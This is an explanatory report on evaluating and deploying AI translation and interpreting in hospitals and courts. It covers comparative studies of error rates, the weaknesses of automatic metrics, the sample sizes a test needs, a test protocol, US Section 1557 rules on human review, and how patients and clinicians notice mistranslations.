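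Studies of language models have found better results in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), physicians and interpreters gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations of 100 real discharge sheets an average score of 4.9 out of 5. One reviewer flagged a single sheet for its word for "concussion", which was a legitimate regional alternative. The study had no professional translations for comparison, and the team had refined its prompt on other sheets from the same hospital.

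Professional translators still scored higher than AI in a language with less training data. *Labadain-MedQA* (De Jesus and Nunes, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Two health professionals rated 100 medical questions and answers without knowing whether a person or the model had translated them. The human translations averaged 4.43 and the model's averaged 4.02. The study set no margin, but the 0.41 gap would have failed both the Seattle and the Houston tests.

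### Natural speech and wearable devices

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real clinic visits. The passages kept the hesitations and unfinished sentences that make doctors' speech less tidy than their writing. The early 2026 version of Google Translate translated each passage into six languages, as did one trained interpreter per language. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated everything back into English for scoring.

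| Language | Passages with a clinically significant error, Google Translate | Passages, interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one error, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient could take this to mean the medicine is only for mornings without a headache.

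An investigator read the doctors' words aloud to the app, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. A clear voice close to the phone probably helped the app, but reading aloud may lose the pauses and emphasis that show where one thought ends and the next begins.

The app's translations and the interpreters' were also scored by different researchers. The two had agreed well on a trial set of 20 passages, but a stricter scorer could still have created part of the gap. A clinician then judged which errors mattered without knowing which translations were the app's, but reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong. These flaws make the exact rates uncertain but are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 28 errors and 4. The results for any single language are much weaker. One interpreter made three of the four human errors, so the Amharic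 result may reflect that person more than the profession. None of the interpreters had national certification.

*Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology* (Anisman, Pudik et al., 2026) tested devices that translate while the other person is still talking. Medical translators acted out three scripted visits for nose and sinus problems, and interpreters rated the errors on the same severity scale as the Seattle study. In Spanish, they found two clinically significant errors in 116 sentences with Apple's AirPods and seven with Meta's smart glasses. In Mandarin, which the glasses did not support, they found nine in 91 sentences with the AirPods.

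The devices handled drug names such as Tylenol and Eliquis well but got some ordinary words wrong, turning "liver disease" into "liberty disease". One device left out the word "not", which reversed an instruction. A Spanish visit took 5.6 minutes with AirPods, compared with 8.3 minutes with an interpreter in the room. But the researchers only timed the interpreter's visits and did not score them, so we cannot tell from the study whether an interpreter would have made fewer than two errors. The visits were also short and took place under ideal conditions.

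### Why the results differ

The studies' error rates look further apart than they are because one is per passage and the other is per sentence. Google Translate made a significant error in 14.3% of Feinberg and colleagues' Spanish passages, while the AirPods made one in 1.7% of Spanish sentences. A 78.5-word passage contains about five 15-word sentences. If errors are independent, 14.3% per passage corresponds to about 3% per sentence, which is less than twice the AirPods' rate rather than eight times it.

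The same calculation applies to written translation. *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which over 90% of sentences in Chinese discharge instructions were free of errors that could affect understanding or care. This can't be compared directly with the Seattle result, where 52% of Chinese sections had an important error, because one study counted sentences and the other counted sections. If 10% of sentences contain an error, 41% of five-sentence sections will contain at least one. Spoken systems also look different when evaluators count errors by visit. The AirPods made nine Mandarin errors, or three per visit.

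Language explains much of the remaining difference. In the Seattle study, the same developer's engine matched professionals in Spanish but made important errors in nearly every Somali section. The best system can also change with the language, so a hospital that tests only in Spanish learns little about how well a system will work for its Vietnamese-speaking patients. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites research in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese.

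Scripted visits are easier to interpret because actors finish their sentences and do not talk over each other. LingualAI's three visits also came from a single specialty. The doctors in Feinberg and colleagues' study changed direction mid-sentence, as real doctors do, but that study also used a different system and different languages, so it can't show how much of the error rate comes from natural speech.

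Raters apply different standards. The Seattle translators gave the professional Spanish versions an average of 4.20 for fluency, while the Houston clinicians gave the interpreters 4.86. The translators rated text and the clinicians rated speech, but the translators may also have been stricter. A 0.2-point shortfall may therefore mean different things in different studies.

Published results also lag behind the technology. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, April 2026) evaluated the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate, none of which is current. ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, while the other two did. But the study used only four instruction sheets and one translator per language.

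None of these clinical studies used blinded raters to compare a language model released in 2026 with professionals. The nearest are Feinberg and colleagues' test of the early 2026 Google Translate app and Anyaegbuna and colleagues' test, which covered models from 2025 and used only automatic scores. Evaluation outside medicine is more up to date. *In the Blind* (2026) describes this year's WMT evaluation, a large annual comparison of translation systems, in which people marked 561,481 errors by 48 systems. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human reference translations are no longer the best available. Current models have probably narrowed the gaps found in the clinical studies, but general texts contain few doses and warnings, so a hospital still has to test the models on its own material.

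### What automatic scores miss

Automatic scores are appealing because they need no bilingual raters. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study that compared such scores with human review of Spanish translations by language models. The scores included BLEU, ROUGE and NIST, which all count shared words, though NIST gives more weight to informative ones. A fourth score compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

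Reviewers also used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for assessing qualities such as accuracy, terminology and fluency. The automatic scores and MQM often indicated high quality where clinicians found problems. The automatic scores frequently failed to reflect wrong medication instructions, omitted advice about when to return, and errors in negation or urgency. The account gives no error counts, so it shows which kinds of error went undetected but not how often.

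One of the researchers gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food". The two versions share so many words that the wrong one can still get an acceptable score, just as a sign-language translation that drops a "not" can still get a high BLEU score.

Embedding scores handle paraphrases better, but can still miss small changes that matter, such as "daily" for "twice daily". Anyaegbuna and colleagues relied largely on one called LaBSE, where 1 means that two texts match. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 patient documents into eight languages and then back into English. The back-translations' average scores against the originals were between 0.921 and 0.987.

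Professional translations of the same kind of material scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when translated back. The best models probably scored higher because they translated more literally, which made the original wording easier to recover, although they may also have translated better than the professionals. The models' translations closely resembled each other, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because models can share errors. The scores also covered whole documents, so one reversed instruction on a long sheet would barely change them.

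Evaluators often score spoken translation by transcribing the system's audio with a speech recogniser and calculating BLEU from the transcript. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) points out that the choice of recogniser can bias the score. A recogniser may also correctly transcribe speech that patients would struggle to follow because the voice is flat and badly paced, which was LingualAI's main weakness.

Interpreters also condense and rephrase to keep up with a speaker. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviSI*, warn that BLEU and COMET, a trained scoring model, may not reliably distinguish such rephrasing from a change in meaning. They built a language-model evaluator that combines MQM with criteria from professional interpreters, and it ranked English-to-Chinese systems in the same overall order as human raters did. For five other language directions, they had no human ratings and could only show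 that its rankings tended to agree with those of COMET, which they had questioned. An evaluator that ranks systems correctly may also still miss an error such as a dropped "not".

Automatic scores are still useful for narrowing ten candidate systems to two, or for checking whether an update has made a system much worse. The Colorado team recommends using them to choose a model, then reviewing its output with MQM, and then having humans oversee high-risk content. Human reviewers need to record the type of each error as well as its severity. The WMT annotators graded each error as minor or major but recorded no error types, so their data can't show how many major errors were wrong numbers or missing negatives.

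### How many lines a test needs

Suppose a hospital tests an AI interpreter on 33 lines, the number in the LingualAI scripts, and finds no critical errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n lines without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 33 lines, this limit is about 9%. Each LingualAI visit had 11 lines, so even if the test found no critical errors, the true rate could be as high as about one per visit. The hospital needs about 300 lines without a critical error to bring the limit down to 1%. If Carreras Tartak and colleagues' 100 sheets contained no unacceptable translation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

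The hospital needs more lines if it finds any errors.

| Critical errors found | Lines needed to show a rate below about 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

A larger test is also less likely to reject a good system. If a system's true error rate is 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of interpreting 300 lines without an error, but a 97% chance of passing a 630-line test that allows up to two errors. The hospital has to choose the number of lines beforehand, because adding lines until the result looks good would make the test too easy to pass.

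Adding more raters does not make up for testing too few lines. Singh and colleagues planned for seven clinicians to rate each of 33 lines, giving 231 ratings. Because ratings of the same line tend to be similar, they calculated that these were worth about 92 independent ratings. The extra ratings help to estimate an average score, but a critical error that occurs once in 100 lines will probably not appear in 33 lines, however many people listen to them.

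Lines from the same visit are not fully independent either, since a doctor's accent or an unusual drug name can cause several errors. If lines come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is r, n lines are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

With 300 lines from 30 visits and a correlation of 0.05, this comes to 207 lines, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Short extracts from many visits therefore give more information than a few long visits.

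Comparing the system's critical error rate with the professionals' takes even more lines. Suppose the true rate is 2% of lines for both, and their errors are independent. A hospital then needs about 600 lines to have an 80% chance of showing that the system is no more than two percentage points worse. Halving the margin to one point raises that to about 2,400. Few hospitals can do this alone for every language, but several could share test material and raters.

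### A test protocol

The protocol proposed below is for a hospital that wants to use an AI interpreter in outpatient visits. It combines the strengths of the published studies and is meant to avoid their main flaws.

1. **Define the use.** List the languages, types of visit and devices. Test each language and each direction separately, because an interpreter that handles the doctor's English well may handle the patient's Vietnamese badly.
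2. **Choose the human comparison.** Use interpreters with at least 100 hours of training, and several per language so that one person's bad day doesn't decide the result. Also record what patients get now. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A system can fall short of a professional and still be better than an English sheet.
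3. **Collect realistic material.** With consent, take short extracts from at least 60 real visits per language. Keep the hesitations, accents and background noise. Add a separate set of lines with doses, dates, negatives and warnings, and report its results separately, since these lines will be more common in the test than in daily use.
4. **Give both sides the same recordings.** Let the interpreters ask for a repeat if the system can. Save the system's first answer, and count refusals and missing output as failures. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' study, a content filter blocked two of 704 translations.
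5. **Hide the source.** Have one speaker re-record both versions for the ratings of meaning, so that a synthetic voice doesn't give the system away. Check the new recordings against the original output. Rate clarity, pace and delay separately, using the original audio.
6. **Train the raters.** Two bilingual raters who took no part in the interpreting practise on the same 20 lines, discuss their differences, and then score independently. Both raters score both versions of every line, with the two versions well apart. A third rater settles disagreements about critical errors.
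7. **Grade severity.** Use the five-point scale from the Seattle study, and have a clinician who doesn't know the source review every error that either rater scored 1 to 3. Record its type, such as omission, wrong number or reversal.
8. **Set the limits in advance.** For example, require a critical error rate below 1% and a shortfall in meaning of less than 0.20 points. Count scores of 1 and 2 as critical. Write down the number of lines and the method of analysis before anyone hears the output.
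9. **Report the results by line and by visit.** Give the number of critical errors, the upper limit and the interpreters' own count for each language. Don't average across languages.
10. **Try the system in staged visits.** Raters who listen to recordings can't judge delays, interruptions or whether people notice errors. Actors can play patients in ten visits per language, with an interpreter listening who can step in.
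11. **Repeat the test after any major update.** For smaller updates, rerun a fixed set of the highest-risk lines, and keep that set away from the vendor so that nobody can tune the system to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital tests 630 lines from patient visits in each of two languages. In Vietnamese, the system makes two critical errors and the interpreters make three. The upper limit for the system's shortfall in meaning is 0.16, so it passes both tests. In Somali, the system makes 11 critical errors and the interpreters make four. The system's critical error rate in Somali is 1.7% and could be nearly 3%, but averaging the two languages would give about 1%, which might look acceptable. The hospital can go on to staged visits in Vietnamese but should keep using interpreters for its Somali-speaking patients.

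## Deciding when a human must review or interpret

Even an AI interpreter that passes its tests will make some critical errors, so a hospital has to decide which messages also need a person. The AI can work alone, a qualified translator can review its draft before delivery, the AI can interpret with a human on call, or a human can interpret throughout.

Only written translations can be reviewed before delivery, because live interpreting, as Haynes points out, leaves no time to correct the words before the listener hears them. A human on call can help in a conversation only if someone notices a problem. The speakers in Brandenberger and colleagues' staged visits missed over a third of the misinterpreted paragraphs, and would have had no reason to call anyone about those. Haynes describes one vendor, Opalite Health, that lets staff watch translations as they appear and correct them. This can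 catch errors that doctor and patient miss, but it needs a bilingual person for the whole conversation, so it may save little compared with using an interpreter.

These options fit AAC users less well because these users already understand the output, and a second person who rewrites their messages could take over what they say, as facilitators did. For a decision such as consent, a clinic should offer more time and a second question instead of a reviewer.

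### Which messages need a person

Suppose a clinic wants to send two text messages in Spanish. One says, "Your appointment is now on Tuesday at 9." The other says, "Stop taking your blood thinner five days before the operation."

If an AI mistranslates an appointment date, the patient comes on the wrong day and the clinic rebooks. If it mistranslates instructions for stopping a blood thinner before surgery, the patient could bleed during the operation or have a stroke before it, and nobody can undo that harm. The patient can also check the date against an appointment card, but has nothing to check the instructions against. The clinic could therefore send the appointment message using AI alone in a language that has passed its tests, but the blood thinner instructions need a human translator.

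How the clinic gets human help depends partly on how much harm waiting would do. If the operation is three weeks away, a day's delay for review does almost no harm. If it is six days away, an interpreter should phone the patient today. Urgency can justify using AI until a person is available, but it doesn't make the AI more accurate.

Sorting messages by topic alone is risky. Opalite treats routine reminders and educational content as low risk, and flags clinical discussions for human review. But a routine reminder may include "Do not eat after midnight", which is a medical instruction.

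### What Section 1557 requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in US health programmes that receive federal money. As of 20 July 2026, the language rule under it, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations), treats written translation and live interpreting differently.

An organisation may use machine translation for written text, but a qualified human translator must review the translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions will normally meet at least one of these conditions. A nurse who speaks some Spanish cannot do the review unless she is also a qualified translator.

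The organisation must offer a qualified interpreter for live conversation whenever the rule requires interpreting. The rule has no provision for software to interpret first and a human to review the output later. Haynes reports the health department's position that AI cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related conversations, though federal guidance is less strict about administrative ones.

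Apps that speak their translations blur this distinction. According to Slator's article *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the 2022 draft of the rule defined machine translation as text-based but sometimes with audio input or output. The hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter even if a vendor used this definition to argue that its interpreter app was machine translation.

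The rule doesn't define "critical". Deeana Jang, a civil rights attorney whom Haynes interviewed, said this leaves each health system to decide when AI translation is appropriate. A cautious hospital would write down what it counts as critical, with examples, before staff have to decide under pressure.

If no qualified interpreter is immediately available in an emergency that threatens someone's safety, an unqualified adult or even a child may interpret while staff look for one. The qualified interpreter must then confirm or add to what that person said. This exception does not mention software. A hospital that uses an app in such an emergency should at least have the qualified interpreter go over everything again.

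### Whether the rule still applies in late 2026

Two legal changes have caused confusion. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the Section 1557 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for national origin and disability.

In July 2026, HHS changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin. The regulations no longer prohibit policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The Section 1557 requirement for human review therefore remains.

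The July change still matters because a patient who received an unreadable discharge sheet because of careless policy can no longer use Title VI to claim unintentional discrimination. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, explained that both laws had covered such discrimination. The specific duties in the Section 1557 rule therefore matter more. Federal policy has also reversed before. Haynes recounts that the first Trump administration cut back the earlier Section 1557 guidance and the Biden administration restored most of it in 2024, so deployers should check the current text regularly.

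### Courts, disability law and a European rule

US court guidance also distinguishes live speech from writing. The National Center for State Courts published its guidance in *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025). According to an interpreting company's blog post, *Why Courts Are Warning Against Using Google Translate for Legal Matters* (Kaplan, 2026), the center tells courts never to use machine translation for courtroom interactions or to communicate legal rights.

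The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* accepts AI drafts of translated documents if a human reviews them, partly because translators are scarce. The court in Orange County, California, adapted a commercial system to legal vocabulary, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese, and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the results. The State Justice Institute reports that the combination cut costs and sped up cases.

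Practice is less orderly outside the courtroom. CRLA's *Language Access Advocates’ Comments* (2026), a letter from legal aid advocates to a California judicial committee, says that at least 32 county courts had relied on machine translation at counters and clerks' windows at some point since about 2020. An app is safe enough for a question like "Where is courtroom 4?" but not for "How long do I have to answer this eviction notice?", which may sound administrative but can affect the person's rights.

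The Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 1557 require hospitals to communicate as effectively with disabled patients as with others. A hospital must give primary consideration to the aid the patient asks for, although it may choose another that works equally well. Captions may meet this standard for a deaf patient who reads English easily but not for one who depends on ASL. A signing avatar would have to meet the same standard, and current evidence does not show that it can in medical conversations. HHS still enforces this duty, and in September it reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department (HHS, 2026).

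The European Union has a comparable rule for criminal cases. Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects who don't speak the language of the proceedings a right to free interpretation, and to written translation of essential documents such as charges and judgments. Both must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects must be able to complain if they aren't. The directive does not mention machine translation. Its right to complain gives little protection against a fluent mistranslation, because the suspect may not know anything is wrong. Section 1557's review requirement deals with that problem directly, at least for written documents.

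### Translators who edit AI drafts

Reasonably good evidence supports human review before delivery. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of translating 20 real texts from a children's hospital, averaging 75 words each, into six languages. ChatGPT-4o translated them alone, professional linguists edited ChatGPT's drafts, and other linguists translated the English from scratch.

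Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one. The table compares their overall quality with that of the professional translations.

| Language | ChatGPT alone | Edited draft | Minutes to edit | Minutes from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
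| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

In Armenian, ChatGPT alone averaged 2.4, the professional versions 3.6 and the edited drafts 3.9. Across all languages, raters preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. In Somali, the edited drafts scored similarly to the professional versions overall, but lower on fluency and on how much information they preserved.

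Editing an AI draft took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch, a saving of 58%. There was no significant saving for Armenian. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a plan by Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, who warn that correcting a poor draft can take more work than translating normally. They suggest starting with the documents and languages that AI handles well, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish.

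Brewster and colleagues did not report costs. Haynes gives typical prices of 10 to 30 cents a word, so translating a 75-word text from scratch would cost about $7.50 to $22.50. If the price fell in proportion to the time, an edited draft would cost about $3 to $9.50. This estimate is consistent with what vendors told Haynes, that AI-assisted work could save 50–70%. A hospital also has to pay for the software and for checking that review works.

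### Do reviewers miss errors in fluent drafts?

Average ratings don't measure how many dangerous errors a reviewer left in. Brewster and colleagues mention over-reliance as a risk but did not measure it, and their editing times give some reason for concern. Linguists did not spend more time on the drafts that needed more fixing. They edited ChatGPT's Somali drafts, which were among the worst, in 3.9 minutes, but spent 9 minutes on the Spanish drafts, which were already comparable to professional work. Different people edited each language, so some may work faster than others.

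Children's Hospital Los Angeles reports a much larger saving. Its interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating one patient's discharge documents into Spanish, according to Haynes. They now spend five to ten minutes reviewing drafts from the company Jaide Health. If they had saved time at the same rate as Brewster and colleagues' Spanish editors, two hours would have become about 65 minutes. Better drafts, repeated standard text or less careful reading might explain the difference. In Jaide's own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, more than 99% of the Spanish summaries were rated "medically acceptable". That result can't rule out less careful reading, because an interpreter who missed an error would also have rated the summary acceptable.

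The Seattle study by Martos and colleagues shows how many faulty translations a reviewer would have to catch. At its error rates, about 24 of 100 Spanish instruction sheets would have a clinically important error if AI translated them, and about 12 would if professionals did. For Somali, the figures would be about 97 and 32.

To match the professionals in Spanish, a reviewer would have to fix about half of the 24 flawed sheets. In Somali, each AI sheet had about four flawed sections on average. If a reviewer has the same independent chance c of fixing each section, the chance of fixing all four is c⁴. Matching the professionals requires c⁴ to be about 0.67, so the reviewer would have to fix about 90% of the flawed sections. If that much correction is needed, the hospital should consider having the translator start from the English.

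Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a segment unedited. A hospital can also plant errors in some working drafts to see how many its reviewers catch, then remove those drafts before release. It should tell reviewers that it does this and use the results to set workloads, since a reviewer with 60 sheets to clear in a shift has little time to question a sentence that reads well.

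### Routing by quality score

A hospital can use quality estimation software to choose which translations a person reviews. The software scores each translation, and those below a threshold set by the hospital go to a translator. The rest go straight to patients. This saves work when the low-scoring translations contain most of the errors.

Using a score threshold to decide which messages need human review fails on errors that look like good translations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 messages contain critical errors. Thirty-five of these are clumsy and always score below the threshold. The other 15 are fluent and score as high as the 950 correct messages.

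| Threshold | Messages sent for review | Correct messages released | Critical errors released | Share of released messages that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 228 | 760 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Strict | 614 | 380 | 6 | 1.6% |

The strict threshold sends nearly three times as many messages for review and halves the number of errors released. But it also halves the number of correct messages released, so a patient who receives an unreviewed message is just as likely to get a wrong translation. No threshold can reduce that likelihood, because the score doesn't distinguish these 15 errors from correct translations.

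Real scores fall somewhere between perfect separation and this example. Using the quality labels in Mehandru and colleagues' study, a hospital that released only top-grade translations would have sent two of the nine most harmful ones. If it had also released middle-grade translations, it would have sent seven of the nine.

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, gives the example of a patient who uses an idiom for chest pressure, which the AI translates as "discomfort". The doctor hears a milder symptom and puts off further tests. The translation is fluent and fits the conversation, so neither a low score nor a puzzled listener would prompt anyone to bring in a human.

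The score should therefore be used only to add review. A message that contains a dose, a warning, a negation or a question of consent should go to a person whatever its score. In US healthcare, a high score does not exempt a critical text from the review rule. For other messages, a low score can be a reason to send the draft to a translator who would not otherwise have seen it.

### When waiting also does harm

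Error rates alone favour the professionals, but they leave out what happens to a family that has no instructions. Suppose professional translation takes three days. Let w be the harm of going without a readable sheet for those three days, as a fraction of the harm from a sheet with an important error. If A and H are the numbers of flawed sheets per 100 from the AI and the professionals, sending the AI version now does less harm than waiting when

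A < H + 100w, or w > (A − H)/100.

If the family would otherwise never get a translation, w is the harm of having none, and the condition becomes w > A/100. The table shows the results of applying both conditions to the Seattle data.

| Language | Flawed AI sheets per 100 | Flawed professional sheets per 100 | AI now beats waiting if w is above | AI beats no translation if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
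| Spanish | 24 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 88 | 59 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 82 | 38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Somali | 97 | 32 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

For a child who must start a new medicine tonight, three days without instructions could easily do an eighth as much harm as a flawed sheet, so the Spanish AI version would be better than waiting. If the sheet only describes a check-up next month, w is close to zero, and the family can wait whatever language they speak. The Somali AI version is better than no sheet only if having no sheet is almost as harmful as having a wrong one. A wrong sheet may well be more harmful, because a family with no sheet knows to ask.

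The Spanish threshold is especially uncertain because the difference between 24 and 12 was not statistically significant (P = 0.22). A rough calculation puts the true difference between about 6 sheets per 100 in the AI's favour and 30 in the professionals' favour. The formula also treats every flawed sheet as equally harmful. This makes the AI look better than it should in Somali, where its sheets had about four flawed sections each and the professionals' flawed sheets had fewer than two. The AI in the study was an older translation engine, so a hospital should put its own test results into the formula.

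In most hospitals, an interpreter can explain the important instructions by phone before the family leaves, and the reviewed translation can follow. This is better than either a three-day wait or an unchecked sheet, and the nurse can use teach-back to check that the family understood. Haynes reports that phone interpreting costs $2 to $5 a minute, so a ten-minute call would cost $20 to $50.

Human review or interpretation isn't possible if no available interpreter speaks the language. Contra Costa Health, a public system in California, employs 11 interpreters and has particular trouble covering nights and rarer languages such as Khmu. Staff told Haynes about emergency and maternity patients whose languages even an outside phone service could not cover. The county requires human involvement in all direct communication with patients, but gives clinicians limited discretion in emergencies, for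 example to share test results when no interpreter is available.

### What patients prefer

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) summarises a study, led by Gezzer Ortega, of 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients. The patients watched simulated post-surgery visits, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human interpreter on video, and were then interviewed.

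They valued AI for routine or urgent matters because it was quick, convenient and private, and let them speak to the doctor directly. For complex or emotional conversations, they preferred the human interpreter's empathy and cultural understanding. They worried about whether AI could handle dialects and emotion, but also about technical delays and accuracy with video interpreters.

Some patients may not want a human interpreter because of privacy. Someone from a small community may know the interpreter, or may not want another person to hear about an operation. But patients who watch a simulated visit are much better at judging how an interpreter makes them feel than how accurate it is. The sample of patients is also small and covers only one language. Lynch, Witt and Fernandez list patients' perceptions of AI language services, and the effect on trust and understanding, among the questions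 that still need research.

A hospital can give patients a real choice by asking "Would you like a person or a computer to interpret?" instead of "Is the app all right?", which patients may say yes to out of politeness. It should ask in the patient's language, using a recording by a human speaker or signer, and say how long the wait for a person will be. Patients should be able to change their minds at any point with one button, word or sign, without giving a reason.

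The Section 1557 rule supports this arrangement. Language help must be free, and patients may decline it. A patient who wants a relative to interpret has to ask for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. A hospital could sensibly apply the same safeguard when a patient wants to use an app instead of a human interpreter for an important conversation. The doctor may still want an interpreter to listen, because the doctor also depends on the translation.

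### Lower standard or better than nothing?

Lopez Vera argues that routine use of AI in place of qualified interpreters would make a lower standard of care normal for people who prefer a language other than English. These patients often can't detect interpreting errors, and the complaint process may be in English. They also may not know that another company is processing their words. Speakers of Indigenous and less common languages would face the most errors, because AI systems have the least data for those languages.

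Financial pressure could move hospitals in this direction even if nobody intends it. Jeffrey Miller, who directs health equity at a California health plan, told Haynes that if cost and speed become the focus, "quality will not have enough of a voice."

Supporters of wider use compare AI with what patients actually get. Wu and colleagues note that many hospitals don't provide care in the patient's own language, especially at discharge. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. CRLA's letter describes a litigant who didn't know what had happened in a court hearing until it was over. For that person, an imperfect translation on a phone might have been much better than no translation.

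The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lopez Vera explicitly sets aside whether AI can be better than no interpreter and accepts it as a supplement when none is available. The disagreement is over how adopting AI affects later staffing. A hospital that buys an app for the night shift can also use it during the day, when interpreters are on duty, and managers may then see less reason to hire more of them.

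Hospitals can limit this by recording why staff used AI each time. If the reason is "No Khmu interpreter answered," the hospital should try to fill that gap. "It was quicker" means AI replaced an interpreter, and if that reason becomes common in clinical visits, AI has become the standard service rather than a supplement. Managers can also ask whether they would accept the same error rate in the sheets they give English-speaking families. If they wouldn't, they should treat AI as a stopgap and keep paying for interpreters.

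### A decision table

This table is a proposal for US hospitals and courts, and local law may require more. If two rows apply, staff should follow the stricter one. A patient who asks for a human should get one, whichever row applies.

| Message or conversation | Minimum human involvement | If no human is available yet |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours or directions, in a language that passed testing | None, but show the original text too | Send it |
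| Booking or moving an appointment | Human on call | Show the date and time in digits, and phone later to confirm |
| Reminder with a medical instruction, such as fasting | Review before delivery, once for each template | Send only the date and time, and have an interpreter phone with the instruction |
| Discharge or medicine instructions, where AI drafts tested well | Review before delivery | Have a phone interpreter explain them, use teach-back, and send the reviewed sheet later |
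| The same instructions, where AI drafts tested badly | Human translation from the English | Do the same, and don't hand out the AI draft |
| Diagnosis, consent, mental health or possible abuse | Human interpreter throughout | Wait if that is safe, or follow the emergency row |
| Emergency with no interpreter present | Interpreter called at once | Use AI with short sentences, pictures and gestures, then have the interpreter confirm everything |
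| Court hearing or explanation of legal rights | Human interpreter throughout | Postpone it |
| Medical care for a Deaf signer | Qualified sign-language interpreter, unless the patient prefers another aid that works | Use writing or captions if the patient reads well, and keep trying to reach an interpreter |
| Important decision by an AAC user | Nobody rewrites the user's message | Allow more time, and confirm with a second question |

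## Catching and correcting errors in live use

Testing and human review reduce errors, but some will still reach people. Suppose a nurse tells an Arabic-speaking man on Monday, "Keep the bandage dry for two days", and the AI interpreter mistranslates this as "Keep the bandage on for two days". The bandage should stay on for a week. He might reveal the error by asking a question that doesn't fit, such as where to throw the bandage away on Wednesday, by asking the same thing twice, or by looking puzzled. Or he might nod, go home, and come back on Thursday without a bandage.

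### How people notice misunderstandings

Researchers who study conversation call fixing a misunderstanding "repair". *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* counted 2,053 cases of a listener prompting a repair in 48.5 hours of ordinary talk, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

*Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* distinguishes three ways of asking for clarification. A listener can say "What?" to ask about everything the speaker just said, "Who?" to ask about one part of it, or "You mean John?" to check their own understanding. The third is probably the most useful with an AI interpreter. Suppose a nurse tells a patient when to take off his bandage. If he says "What?", she will repeat the sentence and the app may repeat its error. If he says "You mean I take it off on Wednesday?", she can hear what went wrong.

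People confused by a machine-translated message often don't ask for clarification. *Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022) reports on 19 role-played text chats held through Google Translate, in which one participant wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. When part of a message confused them, participants ignored it 60 times, guessed 21 times and asked for clarification 20 times. Senders usually took a roughly relevant reply as a sign that they had been understood.

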